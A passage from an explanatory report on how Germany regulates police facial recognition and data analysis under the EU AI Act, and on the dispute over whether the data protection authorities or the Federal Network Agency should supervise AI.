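|---|---|---|
| Live recognition in public by police | Ban | Ban with three exceptions |
| Recognition from recordings by police | Ban | Allowed as a high-risk use, with conditions |
| Recognition in public by companies | Ban | No specific ban; the GDPR still applies |
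| Emotion recognition | Ban, except for uses such as health | Ban only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

The three exceptions for live recognition cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, imminent threats to life or of a terrorist attack, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes. Normally a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

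The Left Party's members of the Bundestag think these exceptions largely cancel the ban. In the March 2026 motion *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) complained that police may search live for someone merely suspected of a crime. Their complaint omits an important condition, that the suspected crime must be on the Act's list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Their criticism of the rules for recordings is stronger. Police need no approval when they first try to identify a suspect from a recording, and the Act draws no clear line between "live" and "afterwards". By waiting a few minutes, police could come under very different rules, even though the search would affect the person on the platform in almost the same way.

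The AI Act bans one practice behind Clearview's business, the untargeted copying of face images from the internet or surveillance cameras to build recognition databases. It also lets countries adopt stricter rules, and police can use live recognition under one of the Act's exceptions only if their country passes a law allowing it. The decision Kelber cared about therefore came back to the German parliament.

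### Police software and the Constitutional Court

Police can use facial recognition to identify a person and automated data analysis to find what their own files contain about that person. Police forces keep separate databases for case records, wanted people, intercepted telephone connections and much else, which officers traditionally had to search one by one. In 2017 Hesse introduced hessenDATA, based on the Gotham software of the American company Palantir. An officer enters a name, a telephone number or a car registration, and the program displays connections between people, places and events across the databases.

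Besides suspects, the files include people who reported a stolen bicycle or witnessed an accident. If one of them once shared an address with a suspected burglar, the program can display them as part of the suspect's network, even though they gave the police their information for a different purpose.

Police data analysis raises a problem of purpose limitation. Kelber's office held a public consultation in 2021 on the use of AI by police and prosecutors. The GFF coordinated complaints against the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg, which brought the issue before the Federal Constitutional Court.

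The court ruled on 16 February 2023 that the data analysis provisions in both laws were unconstitutional. It accepted that police may in principle use such software to prevent serious crime, but it found two interferences with informational self-determination. One is the reuse of data for a new purpose, which is especially serious if the police obtained the data by bugging a home or intercepting calls. The other is the analysis itself, because combining harmless details can produce new and intimate knowledge and, in extreme cases, something close to a complete profile.

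The court then ruled that the conditions for using the software depend on how strictly a law limits the kinds of data and the methods of analysis. Under strict limits, fairly modest conditions are enough. If the law lets the police combine almost everything, there must be at least a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life, health or liberty. Hesse and Hamburg had set almost no limits on data or methods, yet let the police analyse data to prevent crimes before any such danger had emerged. The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police had not yet used. It let Hesse continue under restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, and Hesse's parliament amended the law that summer.

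This judgment allows a state to use Palantir's software if its law is precise enough. It also confirmed that linking data the police already hold is a new interference, so lawmakers can't treat it as a mere technical convenience.

### The law in late 2026

Kelber left office in September 2024, as the federal government was proposing to let the police search the internet for faces. According to Medienservice Sachsen, the press service of Saxony's government, the Data Protection Conference responded on 20 September with a resolution on the high legal hurdles for facial recognition, and Kelber's successor also criticised the bill. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, stopped the bill in October. The next federal government revived and expanded the plan.

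Parliament has now approved what Seehofer dropped in 2020. On 25 September 2026 the Bundestag passed a new Federal Police Act by 322 votes to 134, with 118 abstentions, according to abgeordnetenwatch's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. The Bundestag had to repeat the final vote because nobody had established in July whether the bill had the required majority of all members. Abendzeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reported the same day that the Bundesrat had also approved the act.

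The Act allows live facial recognition at stations and other places that the Federal Police guard. According to Abgeordnetenwatch, officers may use it, for example, when there is an urgent danger to life or to search for certain missing people. A judge normally has to order it. The Act therefore permits what the European authorities wanted banned in 2021, but it is much narrower than permanent scanning for everyone on a wanted list, and it gives the police the explicit legal basis that had been missing. It separately permits software that searches video for weapons or conspicuous movements, which can work without identifying anyone but still assesses everyone in view.

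Several states are moving in the same direction. *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), an opinion piece that calls these systems unworthy of a democracy, reports that only Mannheim had automated video surveillance of public places a year earlier. Frankfurt and Hamburg have since started, and Berlin and two cities in Baden-Württemberg are preparing to. Frankfurt's system recognises faces live in the area around the main station. *Landtag ermöglicht massive Überwachung in Sachsen* (Pitz, 2026) reports that Saxony, which had let its earlier power lapse, gave its police extensive new surveillance powers in June 2026.

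Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria use Palantir's software under different names, and Baden-Württemberg has decided to introduce it. The federal government wants similar analysis for the BKA and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the government's bills do not stop officers from searching masses of data for one relevant item, and leave open how people can defend themselves against discrimination or a wrong result. In 2019, Kelber demanded a "principle of explainability" in law to address this gap, because a person can hardly challenge a suspicion if nobody can explain how the software produced it.

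Other planned rules would let investigators use data analysis and biometric searches in criminal proceedings. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticises these rules for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's order. The plans are weaker than the new Federal Police Act on the requirement for a judge's order.

The biometric searches would compare a suspect's photo with pictures on the internet, and it is doubtful that this can be done lawfully. According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, a 2025 expert report commissioned by AlgorithmWatch found that such a search is not practicable without first building a database of faces, which the AI Act prohibits if the collection is untargeted. In January 2026, the Bundestag's research service largely agreed that the search needs a database. It also identified ways around the ban, such as building the database for a specific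 investigation, building it without AI, or searching for voices instead of faces. A database for one investigation would be smaller than Clearview's, but the police would still have to collect the faces of many uninvolved people to find one suspect.

The Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on three of the government's bills on 21 September 2026. Parliament's own report, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), describes views ranging from approval, in some cases with requests for improvements, to complete rejection. The headline of Köver (2026), *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, gives the impression that the experts as a group considered the bills unconstitutional. On 20 October, *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) still described the federal powers of analysis as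 planned.

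## Who should supervise the AI Act in Germany, and why did Kelber leave before it was decided?

The state doesn't normally test AI systems before they go on sale. A company that sells software for sorting job applications usually checks for itself whether the product meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and keeps documents to prove it. *Nationale KI-Aufsicht* (Martini and Botta, 2024), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, points out that the Act creates no "AI TÜV" comparable to Germany's vehicle inspections. Once a system is on sale, the market surveillance authority can order the company to correct it or take it off the market, and can impose fines. Because the state checks so little beforehand, it matters a lot who does this job.

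### What the AI Act decides itself

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities. They were largely free to choose, but some of the choices were fixed by the Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, including the one behind ChatGPT, so the German dispute was about who would supervise the systems that companies and public bodies build, sell and use in Germany.

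Article 74(8) limits who may supervise the uses of AI that Kelber worried about most. It covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and elections, and biometric systems used for such purposes. One example is software that helps police judge whether evidence is reliable. A country must assign supervision of these systems either to its data protection authorities or to another authority that is just as independent. The EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement sets the standard for independence. Among other things, the authority's members may not take instructions from anyone, and the authority must have its own staff and budget.

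Article 77 applies whichever authority a country chooses. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including data protection authorities, can demand the documentation that the AI Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their own work. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. They cannot take a product off the market under Article 77, but data protection authorities can still use their GDPR powers to order a company to stop processing personal data.

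### Kelber's offer and the joint bid

At a Bundestag hearing on 24 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Kelber offered to have the data protection authorities take on "certain parts" of supervising AI under the Act, but did not say which. According to the Bundestag's record, he said the authorities already had to examine AI systems that process personal data, so they could do both tasks at the same time without creating double supervision.

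The Data Protection Conference (DSK) asked for much more a year later in its position paper *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, adopted on 3 May 2024 while Kelber was still in office (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024). The federal and state data protection authorities proposed that they become Germany's general market surveillance authorities and that the Federal Commissioner represent Germany on the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate. They accepted exceptions for sectors with their own supervisors, such as cars, finance and critical infrastructure.

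The authorities argued that they had years of experience protecting fundamental rights, handling complaints and working with their European counterparts, and already had the independence the Act requires. They would remain responsible for most AI systems anyway, because most process personal data and the AI Act does not replace the GDPR. A second set of supervisors would make it hard to apply the rules uniformly. Under the DSK's plan, companies and citizens would normally deal with only one authority.

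The plan would have greatly expanded the Federal Commissioner's power. The DSK wanted the federal level to supervise any AI system offered as a product throughout Germany, and the state authorities to supervise systems that companies and state bodies use internally. Kelber's office usually could not order a system's maker to stop offering it, but the plan would have given the office that power.

But this division also weakens the argument that companies would answer to a single authority. The translation company DeepL would have answered to the Federal Commissioner for its product and, on data protection, still to North Rhine-Westphalia's authority. Most companies that sell AI nationwide would likewise have had more than one authority, while those that only use it would have had one.

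The DSK also overstated its legal position. It wrote that data protection authorities were "already" the competent market surveillance authorities for the systems in Article 74(8), although the Act lets a country choose another authority. The European Data Protection Board was more precise when it backed the bid in July. Its *Erklärung 3/2024 zur Rolle der Datenschutzbehörden* (2024) acknowledged this option but recommended data protection authorities for these systems. The board also asked governments to consider them for most other high-risk uses and to provide the extra staff and money. It noted that the Act is unclear about how the AI Office and the data protection authorities should coordinate their supervision of general-purpose models.

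### The case for the Federal Network Agency

The rival candidate was the Federal Network Agency, the Bonn-based regulator of telecommunications, energy, post and rail. It had experience with product safety and had just become Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Martini and Botta compared four existing authorities. They excluded the Federal Cartel Office and the Federal Office for Information Security because neither was independent enough, and rated the remaining two as follows.

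| Criterion | Federal Commissioner | Federal Network Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | Yes | Partly |
| Experience in promoting innovation | Partly | Partly |
| Already works across sectors | Partly | Partly |
| Experience with product safety | No | Yes |
| Experience in approving testing bodies | Yes | Yes |

The two candidates differ in only two rows of the table, product safety and independence. Product safety matters more if the AI Act is seen mainly as product law, and independence matters more if it is seen mainly as protection for fundamental rights. The Act is both, so the table alone cannot decide between the candidates. Martini and Botta recommended the Federal Network Agency if the government wanted AI supervision to resemble the supervision of products and markets, but called it essential to make the agency more independent.

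They had two objections to giving the Federal Commissioner the role. One was that most private companies, such as DeepL, would still have two supervisors. This is a strong objection, but it also applies to the Federal Network Agency. A company whose AI processes personal data still answers to a data protection authority, and now also to the agency, which does not specialise in data protection.

The other objection was that a data protection authority could have a conflict of interest. The AI Act expects national authorities to police the market and also to promote innovation, for instance by running regulatory sandboxes. A data protection authority exists to protect people's rights, and if it also had to promote innovation, it might neglect one or the other. The worry is reasonable, though Kelber had praised sandboxes at the 2023 hearing. The Federal Network Agency has a similar conflict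 in reverse, because it must promote the industry it supervises.

Experts discussed the question in the Bundestag's digital committee in May 2024. heise online's *AI regulation* reported that most of those who named an authority leaned towards the Federal Network Agency. Robert Kilian of the German AI Association wanted the agency to supervise AI until Germany had a separate federal digital authority. He argued that only central supervision would be equally strict everywhere. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, opposed leaving supervision to data protection and consumer advocates because he wanted the rules applied cheaply and practically. For the security authorities he suggested Zitis, the federal agency that develops hacking tools for the police and intelligence services. That would have put a supplier of surveillance technology in charge of checking it, which is hard to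 reconcile with the independence that Article 74(8) requires.

Lajla Fetic, an expert on regulation, considered both the Federal Network Agency and the data protection authorities generally suitable. She had doubts about the latter because the AI Act is primarily a product safety law, but thought they could examine particular uses, such as those in the justice system. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association warned against splitting the work among authorities. Lina Ehrig of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations wanted to spare people who complain a "frustrating ping-pong between authorities".

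The constitution complicated the choice. The states supervise most product markets, and according to the foreword to the Bertelsmann study, complete centralisation would require a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the states. David Roth-Isigkeit, a law professor in Speyer, told the committee that combining a central authority with state authorities for particular sectors would be inadmissible "mixed administration", in which federal and state authorities share a task so closely that nobody can tell who is responsible.

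### How Kelber's term ended

Kelber's five-year term ended on 7 January 2024. The law allowed him a second, but the Bundestag can only elect a candidate whom the federal government proposes. heise online's *New Federal Data Protection Officer found* notes that the interior ministry makes the nomination. The Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office, which the commissioner supervises, belong to that ministry. A commissioner is therefore well protected during a term but needs the ministry's support to get another.

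The government decided not to propose Kelber. Fox (2024) called this extremely worrying in *Checks and Balances*, an editorial in the journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*, and accused politicians of haggling over the succession. Fox recalled that the governing parties had promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to strengthen the commissioner's supervision. Kelber's latest activity report had rated the government's response to his previous recommendations on a traffic-light scale, and all the ratings were red.

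Fox described Kelber as competent, calm and occasionally inconvenient, and suggested that the government disliked the inconvenience. He cited no official reason for the government's decision. His explanation is plausible, but he offered no direct evidence for it.

Kelber stayed on as caretaker, which the law allows for only six months, so his authority to act ended in early July 2024. The Bundestag had elected Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor in Bonn, on 16 May, but the Federal President appointed her only on 3 September, according to the BfDI (2024). The formal handover therefore came about two months after Kelber's caretaker period ended.

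There is no evidence that Kelber lost the post because of the AI Act, and the order of events suggests otherwise. Fox wrote in March 2024 that the government would not propose him, and the DSK made its bid for AI supervision only in May.

The better-known complaint about Kelber was that data protection slowed innovation. Fox cites a late-summer 2023 survey of 500 companies by Bitkom Research, which is linked to the digital industry's association. In the survey, 69% saw the GDPR as a disadvantage against international competitors, and 86% said it had caused innovative projects to fail. These figures measure companies' opinions of the law, but not how many projects would have been lawful with a better design or how many companies were blaming the GDPR for other problems.

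Healthcare was the most prominent example. In 2022 Kelber's office rejected a plan to let patients collect electronic prescriptions with just their insurance card. That November the doctors' association in Westphalia-Lippe suspended its rollout, and critics blamed data protection. Kelber answered that he had objected to an insecure interface, which would have let pharmacy staff look up the prescriptions of people who were not present. He did not object to electronic prescriptions themselves. Patients could use their cards from July 2023, after the developers added a safeguard.

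Both sides can cite this case, because the objection contributed to a delay of several months but also closed a serious gap in a system that was about to hold the prescriptions of millions of people. Parliament then weakened the office's position. Under a digital health law passed in December 2023, the bodies responsible for the health network must consult the commissioner on many technical decisions but no longer need the commissioner's agreement.

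Fox thinks effective control is bound to be inconvenient, even for democratic governments. The list of formal objections and warnings to federal bodies had shrunk from ten pages to just under three in a year, which he took as proof that control works. He may be right, but the list could also be shorter because the office had looked at different things.

Specht-Riemenschneider set a more conciliatory tone. On her first day she promised clear red lines and, below them, a "corridor of the possible" with constructive solutions. Kelber had also put advice before fines, so the two may have differed less in practice than in tone. Specht-Riemenschneider announced her resignation for health reasons in March 2026. The Bundestag elected Moritz Hennemann, a law professor in Freiburg, on 25 June, and she remained in office until 30 September, according to MLex's *Hennemann elected as Germany's new data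 protection commissioner* (2026). Within days of taking over, Hennemann said that AI also needs stop signs and expressed concern about two government bills, as dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) reported.

### What the KI-MIG decided

The government chose the Federal Network Agency. State data protection authorities protested against the government's draft law in September 2025, arguing that it took away tasks the AI Act had intended for them. The Bundestag still passed the law, the KI-MIG, on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat approved it on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). It came into force on 29 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

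The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the market surveillance authority unless the law names another one. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, and the authorities that already check products such as toys and medical devices also check the AI in them. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls this a hybrid approach because companies keep the supervisors they know while the agency coordinates. Its president, Klaus Müller, described the agency as an "enabler".

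The law creates an independent chamber inside the agency for the systems in Article 74(8), made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. The members may not seek or accept instructions, and staff working for the chamber answer only to them during that work. The chamber reports to the Bundestag every year.

The dispute over Article 74(8) is therefore settled in German law for federal bodies, but not conclusively in EU law. The Act did not oblige Germany to choose its data protection authorities, so the protest is too broad if it means that only they could do the job. It is less clear whether the chamber is as independent as a data protection authority. The rule on instructions closely follows the EU standard, but the three people who run the chamber also run an agency that Martini and Botta rated as only partly independent, and the chamber uses that agency's staff and money. Only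 the EU's Court of Justice could settle this question conclusively.

The chamber's powers over the police are also limited. It can examine whether a facial recognition system meets the Act's technical requirements, but not whether the police had proper authorisation for a particular search or met the legal conditions for it. It cannot fine any public body, and if it finds a violation by a federal police force, it must let the responsible ministry comment before taking action, even in an emergency.

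The Federal Network Agency has even less power over the federal tax and customs authorities when they use AI in tax matters. It needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the Act against them. If the two do not agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case and so supervises its own administration.

Each state decides who supervises the AI used by its own public bodies, including the state police, or it can hand the task to the Federal Network Agency. Hesse could therefore have its data protection commissioner supervise the facial recognition system in Frankfurt. The DSK's proposal may still succeed in some states, for some of the systems that matter most to people's rights.

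Elsewhere the data protection authorities have a supporting role. For example, if a rejected applicant complains to the Federal Network Agency about recruitment software and the complaint also concerns personal data, the agency must forward it to the responsible data protection authority. The two must tell each other what measures they plan, and the agency must involve the data protection authority to the extent that the case affects that authority's responsibilities. But the data protection authority has no veto under the KI-MIG. It has a firmer role in the agency's regulatory sandbox, where it assesses whether companies meet the AI Act's conditions for reusing personal data.

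In July 2026, the TÜV association, whose members test products, welcomed the concentration of supervision at the Federal Network Agency and called for a capable authority to be built quickly (TÜV-Verband, *KI-MIG*). A month later, Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, despite its new tasks. The agency already had far fewer staff than it had calculated it needed. The data protection authorities would have needed more people too, so the shortage does not prove that Germany chose the wrong supervisor.

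One of the main arguments against choosing the Federal Commissioner may also be getting weaker. According to heise online, the governing coalition wants to move some of the state data protection authorities' work to the federal office in Bonn and restrict that office's oversight of the intelligence services. If the move includes the supervision of private companies, many of them will have a single federal authority for data protection. In 2024, that would have made it much easier to give the same authority responsibility for AI.
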